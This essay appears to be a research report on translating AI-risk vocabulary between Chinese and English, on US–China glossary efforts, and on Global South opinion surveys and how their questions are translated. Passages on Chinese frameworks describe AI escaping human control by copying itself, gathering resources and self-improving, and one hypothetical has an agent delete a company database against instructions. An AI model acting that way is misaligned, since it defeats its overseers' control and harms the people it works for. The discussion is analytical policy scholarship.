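- **The machine escapes.** Under the heading 脱离人类控制 (*tuōlí rénlèi kòngzhì*, "breaking away from human control"), the framework warns that AI might suddenly become much more capable, gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for power.
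- **Dangerous knowledge escapes.** The framework also applies 失控 to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A terrorist might get it from a chatbot that does exactly what its user asks. English-speaking specialists would call this misuse.
- **The risk itself escapes.** The new principle is meant to prevent 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 (*wēixié rénlèi shēngcún fāzhǎn de shīkòng fēngxiǎn*). In the English this becomes "uncontrolled risks" that could threaten humanity's survival and development, which might mean any serious danger that nobody has dealt with. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article, has "runaway risks", which is better.

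Anyone who counts mentions of "loss of control" in the English will therefore overestimate how much of the framework is about AI that people can't stop. The English can also reverse the meaning of the Chinese. In Tsinghua CISS's English version, terrorists may acquire weapons knowledge "without insufficient management", where the Chinese has 如不能有效管控 (*rú bùnéng yǒuxiào guǎnkòng*, "if not effectively controlled").

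The same passages use 价值对齐 (*jiàzhí duìqí*, "lining up values") for alignment, a calque of "value alignment". *Duìqí* is also the word for aligning text in a word processor. But where the English glossary has "misalignment", the Chinese has 失配 (*shīpèi*, "mismatch"), which shares no character with *duìqí*. Chinese readers therefore can't tell from the word itself, as English readers can, that misalignment is a failure of alignment.

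Chinese commentators saw the new principle as important. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap". Wang said the aim was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Singer and the China Media Project could both cite this list in support of their views.

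TC260 went further in Framework 3.0, released at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The 2025 edition placed its scenario in the future, but the Chinese preface to 3.0 describes AI as already showing signs of 自我递归提升 (*zìwǒ dìguī tíshēng*, "recursive self-improvement"), in which AI helps to make better AI. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether this will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Yet the opening principles still name innovation and development as the 第一要务 (*dìyī yàowù*, "first priority").

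It is harder to tell how far China's leaders share the worry. Official summaries of a major internet conference in late 2025 barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded from this that experts were still driving the discussion of frontier risks. In September 2026, American warnings about extinction attracted attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). CNA, which ran the same story, wrote in its summary that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view would help explain a framework that treats loss of control as one more risk for engineers and inspectors to manage.

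### Survival, crisis and a game about zombies

Existential risk is usually 生存风险 (*shēngcún fēngxiǎn*, "survival risk") in Chinese. In *Existential Risk*, Gittings (2025), who studies Chinese views of such risks at SOAS in London, finds the term mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. He singles out a long review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in the newspaper 经济观察报 (*Jīngjì guānchá bào*, "Economic Observer") on 15 April 2022. Wasil and Durgin also used 生存风险 as a search term when they collected statements by Chinese experts. The term is clear, but it reinforces the common misunderstanding that existential risk means only extinction. People in a permanent dystopia have survived, so a reader who takes the characters literally would not count that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

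Official writers have mostly avoided the term, though English translations can hide this. In 2023 China's State Council published a proposal for a "global community of shared future". In the official English translation, the question of whether civilisation can survive the crises facing the planet has become "an existential issue". The Chinese adjective is 现实 (*xiànshí*, "actual" or "real"), so a Chinese reader understands that the problem has become a practical one. Gittings still finds the sentence striking, with good reason, because it questions whether human civilisation can survive. But the translator introduced the word "existential", so a researcher who searched English versions of Chinese documents for it would find a concept that the Chinese writers had not named. Later Chinese commentary on the document mostly returned to familiar diplomatic themes.

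Some Chinese scientists use the English term "existential risk" or describe extinction outright. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, in a speech quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Chinese and foreign scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in 2024 of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". Both were addressing an international audience. Wasil and Durgin found similar worries in Chinese papers, including one from Peking University on an "intelligence explosion", but they looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common the view is. The topics of the Dialogues also change. Tsinghua AIR (2026), an AI institute whose founder took part in the April 2026 meeting in London,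 reported in Chinese that the joint statement there was about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse.

The English term has also become associated with the United States. A commentary on the website of Tsinghua CISS describes "existential risks" from "frontier models" as American vocabulary that centres on Silicon Valley, presenting its companies as both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it. It contrasts this with China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good". Someone can object to a term because of who benefits from it and still think the risk is real, but a translator who uses 生存风险 may unintentionally take a side.

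Another possible translation is 生存危机 (*shēngcún wēijī*, "survival crisis"). It differs by one character from 生化危机 (*shēnghuà wēijī*, "biochemical crisis"), the Chinese title of *Resident Evil*, a video game series in which a company's viruses turn people into zombies. This resemblance makes the term awkward to use when briefing a minister. We found no dated Chinese text that uses 生存危机 for the risk from AI.

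### Can a bad first translation be undone?

Some members of the effective altruism movement have argued against hurrying to translate their ideas into Chinese, and the zombie problem is one of their examples. The argument applies to AI risk in much the same way. The first version to reach a large audience shapes what people think the subject is. Later writers copy its terms, and opponents attack the version they have heard of. A better translation then has to replace a familiar one, which is much harder than introducing the subject for the first time. In China the authorities might also censor a subject that made a bad first impression, and there might be no second attempt. Those making the argument therefore advise avoiding the mass media, beginning with personal contact with a few experts, and publishing books and academic articles for small audiences until there are good writers who know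 both cultures.

The obvious objection to spending five years looking for the ideal Chinese term is that a headline writer may choose a bad one first. Journalists have to report the latest warning from California the same day, and machine translation will give them a word. In Tanzania, the official terms for "decoder" and "smartphone" failed because they arrived after people had made up their own.

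Terms can also change. English speakers replaced "control problem" with "alignment" within a few years, and the translators of the Chinese pledge revised their English wording in seven months. However, a term is easier to change while only a few specialists use it, which tends to support the original argument.

The argument is therefore convincing against a publicity campaign that uses an untested word, especially where the state controls the press. It is much less convincing against publishing a careful translation with a definition, which people can correct. Talking only to experts also denies the public a say in how to describe a danger, because specialists will have settled the vocabulary before the public first hears of it. In Chinese, it is mostly too late to wait, because TC260 has been putting 失控 into official documents since 2025.

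### Two teams write down what they mean

American and Chinese security experts have tried a more direct solution by writing parallel glossaries. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS have held an unofficial dialogue on military AI since 2019. Each team wrote its own definitions so that the other could see what it meant. Brookings (2024) published the first American glossary that August, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is the Chinese counterpart.

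At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams moved on to terms about risk. They proposed 20 and exchanged definitions for nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary that March, including catastrophic risk and existential risk. It added one more in January 2026, apparently loss of control. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, had written the Chinese entry on loss of control a few weeks earlier.

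The first glossaries showed mismatches between Chinese and English terms. The Chinese team reported that "chain of command" has no exact Chinese equivalent and that the nearest term means "command relationship". It described "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, as an idea from academic papers with no official military standing in China. The Chinese experts take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as checking the target. The Brookings definition is stricter, requiring operators to know enough to judge whether the strike is lawful and to have the training to control the weapon. A tired officer who confirms many strikes in quick succession might meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

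American and Chinese uses of "controllability" differ in whether control can be partial. Brookings defines it as the ability to understand, regulate and manage how an AI system decides and what it produces, which is a matter of degree. The power to switch off a misbehaving system belongs to a separate American term, "governability", which comes from the US Defense Department. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 lists controllability (可控性, *kěkòngxìng*) among the qualities that countries should improve in AI. But when the Chinese experts define trustworthy AI, they require it to stay "always under human control", which allows no degrees. If an American reports that a system is fairly controllable, meaning it as a normal engineering assessment, a Chinese colleague could take it as an admission of failure.

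### A fifth of humanity

Brookings defines an existential risk as an event that does lasting harm to at least a fifth of the world's people, or that makes half the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable at once, even if only temporarily. A catastrophic risk meets the same thresholds within one country. The Chinese definitions of these two terms were not found, so it is unclear whether the Chinese team accepted numerical thresholds.

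The American thresholds include events that Bostrom and Ord's definition leaves out. If an AI system designed a popular medicine that left 1.7 billion people slightly deaf in one ear, Brookings would call the risk of this existential, because it would permanently harm a fifth of humanity. But people would go on much as before, and humanity's long-term potential would be intact. A cyberattack that knocked out more than half the world's power grids, ports and telephone networks for a week would also meet the Brookings definition, which explicitly includes temporary damage, while Bostrom and Ord require the damage to be permanent. The Black Death is a historical example of the difference, because by some estimates it killed a fifth of the people then alive, but humanity recovered.

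The definition can also miss cases that Bostrom and Ord include, because it requires an "event". If people handed decisions to AI one by one over sixty years, until they could no longer take any of them back, there might be no identifiable event.

Brookings took the thresholds from *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about defence planning in the 1960s by two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith. American planners judged that threatening to destroy roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet Union's population and half its industry would be enough to deter it. They did not choose these figures to measure whether humanity could recover.

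Numerical thresholds also produce odd results in talks with China. By the population test, harm to 80,000 people in Iceland would be a national catastrophe, but an accident that killed 200 million people in China would not, because China has about 1.4 billion people. A Chinese delegate would be unlikely to agree to that. In defence of the American team, numbers can be checked, while nobody can measure how much of humanity's potential a disaster has destroyed. A threshold might suit a rule about when two governments must call each other, but it would need a different name.

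### Is a disobedient machine out of control?

Loss of control is the only risk term for which definitions from both Brookings and Tsinghua CISS are available, and the two are almost the same. Brookings defines it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because the system is misaligned, deceives them, improves itself or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS notes that Chinese writers had no established definition of the term as applied to AI, and proposes that it means either that people cannot effectively supervise the system and intervene, or that the system does not operate according to the goals people intended.

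The second alternative is much wider. The Americans treat misalignment as a possible cause of losing control, but under the Chinese definition a system that departs from its intended goals is already 失控, even if someone could switch it off immediately. A video app that keeps a child up late against its makers' intentions would count, although a parent can take the tablet away.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Applied to AI, the tests could give opposite answers. If an army builds an autonomous drone and plans its mission, and the drone hits a bus that nobody ordered it to hit, the army has overall control of the drone but not effective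 control of the strike. A government that wanted to avoid blame would therefore prefer the effective control test.

### Whether the glossaries help

Parallel definitions help readers see that American and Chinese experts use "loss of control" for different sets of incidents. Before the exchange, an American and a Chinese expert could have agreed that it was dangerous without noticing the difference. The format is also sensible because a single joint definition would have tempted both sides to hide that difference with vague wording.

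The glossaries are not binding, though. Brookings states that its definitions are not official and that government policy overrides them. An official who answers the phone during a crisis may never have seen the glossaries. Fewer than half of the 20 risk terms proposed for Munich got definitions from both sides there. The text also needs more proofreading, as it contains mistakes such as "without insufficient management." No published evidence shows that the glossaries have prevented a misunderstanding, and such evidence would be difficult to get.

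A small experiment could test the two definitions by giving Chinese and American officials the same short descriptions of incidents and asking which ones count as loss of control. One might describe an AI agent that deletes a company's database against instructions but stops as soon as an engineer tells it to. This is 失控 under the Chinese definition but probably not loss of control under the American one. If the two governments had promised to notify each other of every loss of control, Chinese officials would report the incident and then wonder why the United States never reported any like it. Attaching a list of agreed examples to the promise, in both languages, would prevent this misunderstanding more reliably than either definition.

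## What surveys find about AI worry in the Global South

Pollsters have a minute or two per question, so they mostly avoid terms like "loss of control", which security experts can spend months defining. They ask whether AI makes people nervous or will take their jobs. The common summary of the answers, that the Global South is optimistic about AI and the West is worried, is partly right, but how well it holds depends heavily on the survey.

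### Two surveys of seven countries

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, has the broadest samples. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports its interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, along with separate surveys of Americans. Eight of the countries are in the Global South: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Pew interviewed people there face to face, so those without internet access could take part. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

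The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor roughly every year since 2022. Ipsos (2024) said that one edition had no outside sponsor. For the latest, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 people under 75 online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. The survey covered China, Thailand, Peru and several other Southern countries, but South Africa was the only African one. Ipsos warns that its samples in most of these countries are more urban, more educated or better off than the population. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous".

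The first three columns of figures in the table come from Poushter and colleagues, and the other three come from Ipsos. All are percentages, and the United States is there for comparison.

| Country | Mainly concerned, 2025 | Mainly excited, 2025 | Both equally, 2025 | Nervous, 2026 | Excited, 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 16 | 39 | 63 | 79 | 80 |
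| Indonesia | 32 | 14 | 49 | 43 | 76 | 77 |
| Kenya | 31 | 17 | 43 | no data | no data | no data |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | 36 | no data | no data | no data |
| South Africa | 30 | 18 | 42 | 53 | 68 | 66 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 37 | 41 | 52 | 56 |
| Mexico | 35 | 13 | 47 | 51 | 63 | 66 |
| United States | 50 | 10 | 38 | 64 | 33 | 38 |

The 2025 figures do not add up to 100% because some respondents gave no answer, including 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians. Taken alone, the 2025 figures suggest little enthusiasm for AI anywhere, while the 2026 figures suggest that most of the Global South is very enthusiastic.

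### Hopeful and nervous at once

In India, 63% of respondents agreed that AI made them nervous and 79% that it made them excited. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. By the same calculation, at least 21% agreed with both in South Africa and at least 14% in Mexico. In the United States the figures add up to 97%, so it is possible that no one agreed with both. When Poushter and colleagues offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, it was the most common answer in every country in the table except Brazil and the United States.

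A nurse in Pune may reasonably be glad of an app that translates her patients' questions and still worry that a chatbot will replace her brother at the call centre. The 2025 AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2025) found this pattern across 30 countries. On average, 38% of workers expected AI to improve their own job and 16% expected it to make their job worse. For the job market as a whole, 35% expected AI to make things worse and 31% expected it to make things better.

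Part of the excitement and nervousness about AI that Indians report may come from a tendency to agree with survey statements in general. In the 2026 edition, 63% of Indians agreed that they trusted AI tools and so didn't check their work, and 67% agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway". At least 30% must have agreed with both, and those answers are hard to reconcile.

Even so, Ipsos' *The AI Enigma* (2025) describes India's position as "somewhat unique", because Indians are about as excited about AI as people elsewhere in Asia but also fairly nervous. They are about as nervous as Americans, who are less than half as excited.

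### India's fourteen points

According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2. Stanford HAI took the figures from the AI Monitor and does not explain the rise in nervousness.

Ipsos (2024) found that 58% of Indians were nervous about AI in 2023 and 51% in 2024, before the rise to 65% in 2025. Part of that 14-point rise is a recovery from the 2024 figure, which looks unusually low. Over the two years from 2023, nervousness rose by 7 points.

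The number of people without an opinion also fell, which the headline figures hide:

| India | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me nervous, 2024 | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI makes me nervous, 2025 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| AI makes me excited, 2024 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| AI makes me excited, 2025 | 65% | 26% | 9% |

Among people who had an opinion, the share who were nervous rose from 62% to 72%, and the share who were excited fell from 76% to 71%. Excitement therefore looks steady overall only because more people answered the question.

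It is less clear what Indians had become nervous about. Fear of losing their jobs does not seem to explain it, since the share who thought AI likely to replace their own job within five years rose only from 54% to 55%. The share who expected AI to improve the job market was 48% in both years, and the share who expected it to improve their own job rose from 46% to 55%. Trust in AI companies to protect personal data also rose, from 60% to 66%. Expectations for the economy fell by 3 points, too little to explain much. Indians seem to have become more nervous about AI in general without becoming much more pessimistic about any of the particular things Ipsos asked about. Something in the news may have caused this, but no published evidence shows what.

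"Indians" is also too broad a word here. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 people in India face to face and 400 online, all from the better-off classes in towns and cities, so the figures don't cover villages. In 2026 it switched to about 1,000 people online. Excitement rose from 65% to 79%, and nervousness fell from 65% to 63%. Ipsos does not treat this as a trend and leaves the earlier Indian figures out of its 2026 charts. The 14-point rise in excitement probably comes from the change of method, which is a good reason not to rely much on a 14-point rise in nervousness.

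### Jobs, privacy and disinformation

General questions about nervousness don't reveal what people are nervous about. People in several of the supposedly optimistic countries are more worried about their jobs than Americans are. In 2026, 58% of Indians, 56% of Indonesians, 46% of South Africans, 42% of Brazilians and 35% of Mexicans told Ipsos that AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of Americans.

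54% of Indians expected AI to improve their country's job market, compared with 18% of Americans. Perhaps many Indians expect to lose one job to AI and find a better one. South Africans were almost evenly split, with 43% expecting the job market to improve and 41% expecting it to get worse.

Stanford HAI writes that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, India and Mexico expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. Readers should treat this figure with caution, because the chart Stanford HAI cites shows answers to a different question, about whether advancing science and medicine or protecting industries through regulation should come first. The chart credits Ipsos and Google. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online for Google in 21 countries, including Nigeria, between 22 September and 10 October 2025.

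*Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports on a survey, mainly about privacy, of 13,515 internet users in 16 countries between 21 February and 7 March 2025. Carleton University, the Canadian think tank CIGI and Ipsos conducted it with backing from Canada's social science research council. The Southern countries were Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. When asked "How concerned are you about your online privacy?", 98% of respondents in Kenya said they were concerned (87% very concerned), as did 95% in India and South Africa, 85% in Indonesia and Mexico, and 81% in Brazil.

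These people do not necessarily blame AI. Across Kenya and South Africa, 45% of respondents thought AI would increase personal privacy and 33% thought it would reduce it. Among North Americans, 15% expected an increase and 51% a reduction. The Kenyans and South Africans may hope that AI will catch fraudsters, or they may simply trust it more. When Hampson and colleagues asked "To what extent do you trust AI and the various forms of AI?", 76% of the Kenyan and South African respondents expressed trust, compared with 31% of North Americans.

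The share of Indonesians who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data fell from 72% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. This fall is as large as India's rise in nervousness, and the Indonesian figures are easier to compare across years than India's because Ipsos interviewed people online both times.

Ipsos's question about disinformation is badly worded. It asks whether AI will make "the amount of disinformation on the internet" better or worse, or leave it the same. In 2025, 49% of Indian respondents chose "better", which presumably means less disinformation, but an Ipsos press release for India (2025) described the same 49% as expecting an upsurge. In 2026, the share choosing "better" was 58% in India, 41% in Indonesia and South Africa, 34% in Mexico and 31% in Brazil. Some of these respondents probably also took "better" to mean more disinformation, and the survey does not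 show how many.

### Loss of control and extinction

Only one of these surveys is known to have found loss of control among people's main worries. The London research firm Public First conducted it, polling more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (June 2026) reports that slightly more than one in three people named the development of AI as one of their biggest worries for the next five years. The most common fears included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

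This is useful evidence that the fear exists outside specialist circles. But GZERO Media gives no figures for it by country, so the fear could be common in Nigeria and Indonesia, or Americans and Canadians could account for most of it. GZERO Media also does not report the wording of the question, the dates of the interviews or who paid for them.

Hampson and colleagues asked two questions that bear indirectly on whether people can keep control of AI. The first was whether AI would increase or decrease "the control people have over their own lives". Across the 16 countries, 31% expected an increase, 31% a decrease and 39% no effect. This question is broader than whether people can stop an AI system. If a bank uses AI to refuse a man a loan, he has less control over his life even if the bank has full control over the AI. The second question was about trust, which fell as the AI described became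 more capable, from 51% for AI that does one narrow task to 40% for AI that surpasses people at practically everything. Again, they give no figures by country.

The 2026 AI Monitor does have country figures on a related subject, people's willingness to hand tasks over to AI. Ipsos asked how comfortable people would be if AI primarily performed the task of helping their country achieve its security and defence goals. In India 77% were comfortable, compared with 65% in South Africa, 58% in Indonesia, 54% in Brazil, 52% in Mexico and 32% in the United States. People who are comfortable with this may not have considered that the system could escape control, or they may assume that an officer will always be able to switch it off, and the question doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

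None of these surveys appears to include a question about human extinction for any country in the Global South, though other pollsters may have asked one. The closest wording to the language of existential risk is in the 2024 AI Monitor, where Ipsos writes of "fairly existential wonder and worry" about whether AI will change or replace people's jobs.

These surveys therefore cannot show that people in the Global South take the risk of extinction less seriously than Americans do. An Indonesian who likes AI products could also believe that a much more powerful system might kill everyone. Most of the figures also predate the warnings that newspapers reported in autumn 2026. Ipsos finished its interviews in April, and GZERO Media had the results of the Public First poll by June.

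### How optimistic is the Global South?

Three of the surveys support the claim that people in the Global South are optimistic about AI. In the Public First poll, Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada were the most negative. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* adds that attitudes to AI have become more negative in the West, with net positivity among Britons aged 18 to 24 falling from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Hampson and colleagues' figures on trust and Ipsos's figures on excitement also support the claim.

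In interviews by Poushter and colleagues, people in the Global South were slightly less worried about AI than people in high-income countries, and no more excited. The median share of people who were mainly excited was 15% across eight countries in the Global South and 15.5% across 16 high-income countries. The medians for concern were 31.5% and 36%. These figures leave out Turkey, which is hard to classify, but including it would change neither comparison much.

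The surveys disagree partly because they sampled different people. An online poll in Nigeria, for example, misses people who have never used the internet. The questions also differ. Someone who is very excited and slightly nervous can agree with both of Ipsos' statements, but has to compare the two feelings when an interviewer asks which is stronger.

Brazil can look like one of the most hopeful countries in the world about AI or one of the most worried, depending on the survey. It is the fourth most positive country in the Public First poll and among the less nervous in the AI Monitor. But in face-to-face interviews, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, close to the American 50%, and only 10% were mainly excited.

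Even in the AI Monitor, people in the South differ from people in the West more in how excited they are about AI than in how nervous they are. In 2026 the average share of people who were nervous was 52% in Asia and the Pacific, 50% in Europe and 47% in Latin America. Excitement varied much more, at 64%, 39% and 56% respectively. North America is the exception, with 65% nervous and 29% excited. Comparing India with the United States therefore exaggerates the gap between the South and the rest of the rich world. People in South Korea, a rich country, were about as excited as people in Indonesia.

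The optimism is not clearly growing either. Stanford HAI reports that the global share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but Ipsos' own average for 2025 was 56%. Stanford HAI also had data for China, but adding one country could have raised the average by only about a point. In 2026 Ipsos' average was 55%, and the share had fallen since 2025 in 17 of the 28 countries with figures for both years, including Indonesia, where it fell from 85% to 77%.

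Broadly, people in the Global South who have internet access are more hopeful about AI than North Americans and about as nervous as Europeans. For people without internet access, the best evidence comes from the face-to-face interviews, which show mixed feelings and a good deal of uncertainty.

### Youth, growth, news and exposure

One of several explanations for why hopes are higher in some countries is that their populations are younger. Age matters in parts of Latin America. Poushter and colleagues found that 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% of those under 35. But they found no significant age difference in India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria. If older and younger Nigerians feel much the same about AI, the country's young population cannot explain much about its attitudes.

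Ipsos also found that a country's median age did not account for the pattern. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study, a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to Stanford HAI, the differences between countries in that survey also remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Being young may not make people calmer, since people under 35 were both the most excited and the most nervous age group in the 2026 AI Monitor.

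Ipsos prefers an economic explanation. People are more excited about AI in countries where more of them expect it to help the economy. This is plausible, and India and China fit it well. But people may give both answers because they like AI in general, in which case the economic expectations don't explain the excitement.

Indonesia doesn't fit this theory well. The share of Indonesians who expected AI to improve the economy fell from 58% in 2023 to 54%, then 49%, then 38% in 2026, but the share who were excited about AI was 75% in 2023 and 76% in 2026. If economic hopes drove excitement, it should have fallen too. South Koreans are also very excited about AI, although only 39% expect it to improve the economy.

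In 2026 Ipsos suggested that people who want to change their country's situation see technology as a shortcut. Its own data give this limited support, because the belief that the economy is rigged was only weakly related to the belief that AI will improve the economy.

Another explanation is that people in different countries hear different things about AI. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) write in an article on their survey in *Ipsos Global Survey* that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to improve access to health care and to public and financial services, while people in rich countries associate it with lost jobs, bias and disinformation. News coverage could well produce this difference, but the published results do not show what respondents had read or watched. The article also describes the 76% who trust AI as people in "the Middle East and Africa", although the sample included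 nobody from the Middle East and only Kenyans and South Africans from Africa.

People in poorer countries are less aware of AI, but that does not seem to explain why they are positive about it. In 2025, 49% of Kenyans, 43% of Indonesians and 35% of Indians said they had heard or read nothing about AI. If knowing more made people more worried, those who had heard a lot about AI should be the most worried, but Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries they were more likely to be mainly excited.

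In 2026, the charity Restless Development surveyed young people with researchers from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. The survey covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 from Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain for comparison. The researchers' article, republished by Stuff (2026), reports that nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning, and half expected it to improve their work and economic opportunities within five years. In each country, between 32% and 50% worried about AI's effect on their future income.

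The more often these young people used AI, the more they worried about it. Daily users worried most about who owns their data and about the power of AI companies. Mental health was the only subject on which people who did not use AI worried slightly more.

The two findings are compatible if using AI makes people more hopeful overall but also gives them more specific things to worry about. Someone who asks a chatbot about her health every day may find it very useful and still wonder where her questions go, which someone who has never used one has little reason to do. The young people surveyed are not typical, though, since two-thirds of them used AI every day. There were also fewer than 200 per country on average, so the survey is better evidence of what keen young users think than of what Kenyans or Indians in general think.

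A 25-year-old student in Zimbabwe pointed out that AI tools learn from the world's major languages, "unlike Shona", and a Ugandan complained that AI barely knows how to spell Luganda. Most participants saw AI safety as a problem of governance more than of technology. The article does not report their views on AI systems that nobody can stop.

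## Whether survey answers can be compared across languages

In 2025, 50% of Americans but only 19% of Indians said that AI mainly made them concerned. Americans may well worry more. But among the Indian respondents, most presumably heard the question in an Indian language, a quarter gave no answer, and more than a third had heard nothing about AI. Any of these factors can make the results differ between two countries whose people feel the same, or hide a real difference.

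### From an English draft to an interview

Pew Research Center writes its survey questions in English and works with two outside agencies to translate them, according to its *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022). Staff first check the questions for American idioms. In one survey of India, for example, they asked which of two statements was "closer to" people's opinions, so they gave the translators alternative phrases to show that they did not mean physical distance. An agency in the country then translates the questions, and a second agency checks the translation line by line. The two typically exchange comments at least twice before they agree, and Pew can settle any remaining disagreements.

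In the Indian survey, Pew wanted to ask parents of every faith whether their children read scripture, but the first Hindi translation referred only to Hindu scriptures, so a Muslim father whose daughter read the Quran every day could truthfully have answered no. The checker suggested a more general word. Interviewers then tested the questionnaire in 100 interviews with speakers of 16 local languages.

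A translation mistake could be harder to catch in a question about AI, because the checker may not understand the English term any better than the translator does. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives the questions only in English, so its readers can't tell which word interviewers in Lucknow or Nairobi used for "concerned". The English word can mean anything from mild unease to serious worry, so a translator has to choose how strong a word to use. A translation can easily end up stronger than the original, as when Hindi newspapers use आशंका (*āśaṅkā*), which suggests dread, for "chance".

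Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire Design and Translation* explains that Pew reuses its translations in later surveys so that it can compare answers over time. As a result, a slightly wrong word can stay in a questionnaire for years. If this happens in India, Pew can still compare Indian answers from one year to the next, but every comparison with American answers is off by the same unknown amount.

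### What back-translation misses

Researchers traditionally check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One translator puts the questions into another language, such as Swahili, a second who has not seen the original puts them back into English, and researchers compare the two English texts. Pew Research Center (2012) described this as its standard procedure. It is quick and catches plain mistakes, such as the Zulu phrase for "human-in-the-loop" that came back as "a human-machine interaction".

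Back-translation can easily miss a word's second meaning. A translator who puts "AI safety" into Hindi will probably use सुरक्षा (*surakṣā*), which also means "security", and the back-translator will probably turn it into "safety" again. The two English texts will then match, even though a respondent in Patna may have thought the question was about hackers. The same could happen with *usalama* in Swahili.

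A good back-translator can also hide a bad translation. The Indonesian version of the NCSC's security guidelines has *injeksi cepat* ("quick injection") for "prompt injection". A back-translator who knew the subject might guess the intended term and write "prompt injection", so nobody would notice the mistake. A bad back-translation can suggest an error that isn't in the translation being checked. Punjabi Jagran's English version of its own headline changed "death" to "famine", although the Punjabi was correct.

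Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation* warns that back-translation may also miss how formal the wording is. The textbook Hindi term for AI, कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता (*kṛtrim buddhimattā*), translates back to "artificial intelligence" even if a farmer taking the survey has never heard the term.

For these reasons, many researchers now prefer to have a team translate the questions. Two or more native speakers translate separately, then discuss the drafts with other bilingual experts, and someone who knows the study makes the final decision. Interviewers then test the translation on a small group. Pew uses a version of this method with its two agencies.

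### What the interviewer says AI is

Before asking how people felt about AI, Pew Research Center's interviewers told them that it is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much they had heard about it. In Indonesia, 54% had heard at least a little, yet 95% said whether they were excited, concerned or both. At least 41% of Indonesians therefore expressed feelings about AI without having said they had heard of it. In India the equivalent figure is at least 28%. These people must have relied mostly on the introduction, so their answers depend heavily on how that one sentence was translated.

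Interviewers for the World Risk Poll introduced AI differently. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a London charity that promotes engineering safety, has run the poll every two years since 2019, and the polling company Gallup does the interviews. In 2021 the interviewers spoke of "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025). They then asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years. Someone who had never heard of AI could easily welcome software that recognises pictures, which many phones have, but fear a robot that makes its own decisions, which sounds like a character in a film.

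If people asked what the description meant, interviewers told them to go by their own understanding and to say so if they had no opinion. This kept interviewers from improvising their own definitions, but left respondents to imagine quite different machines.

In a poll of 121 countries, 39% expected AI mostly to help and 28% expected it mostly to harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected mostly harm, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia, according to the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. These regional results do not fit the common picture of a hopeful Global South.

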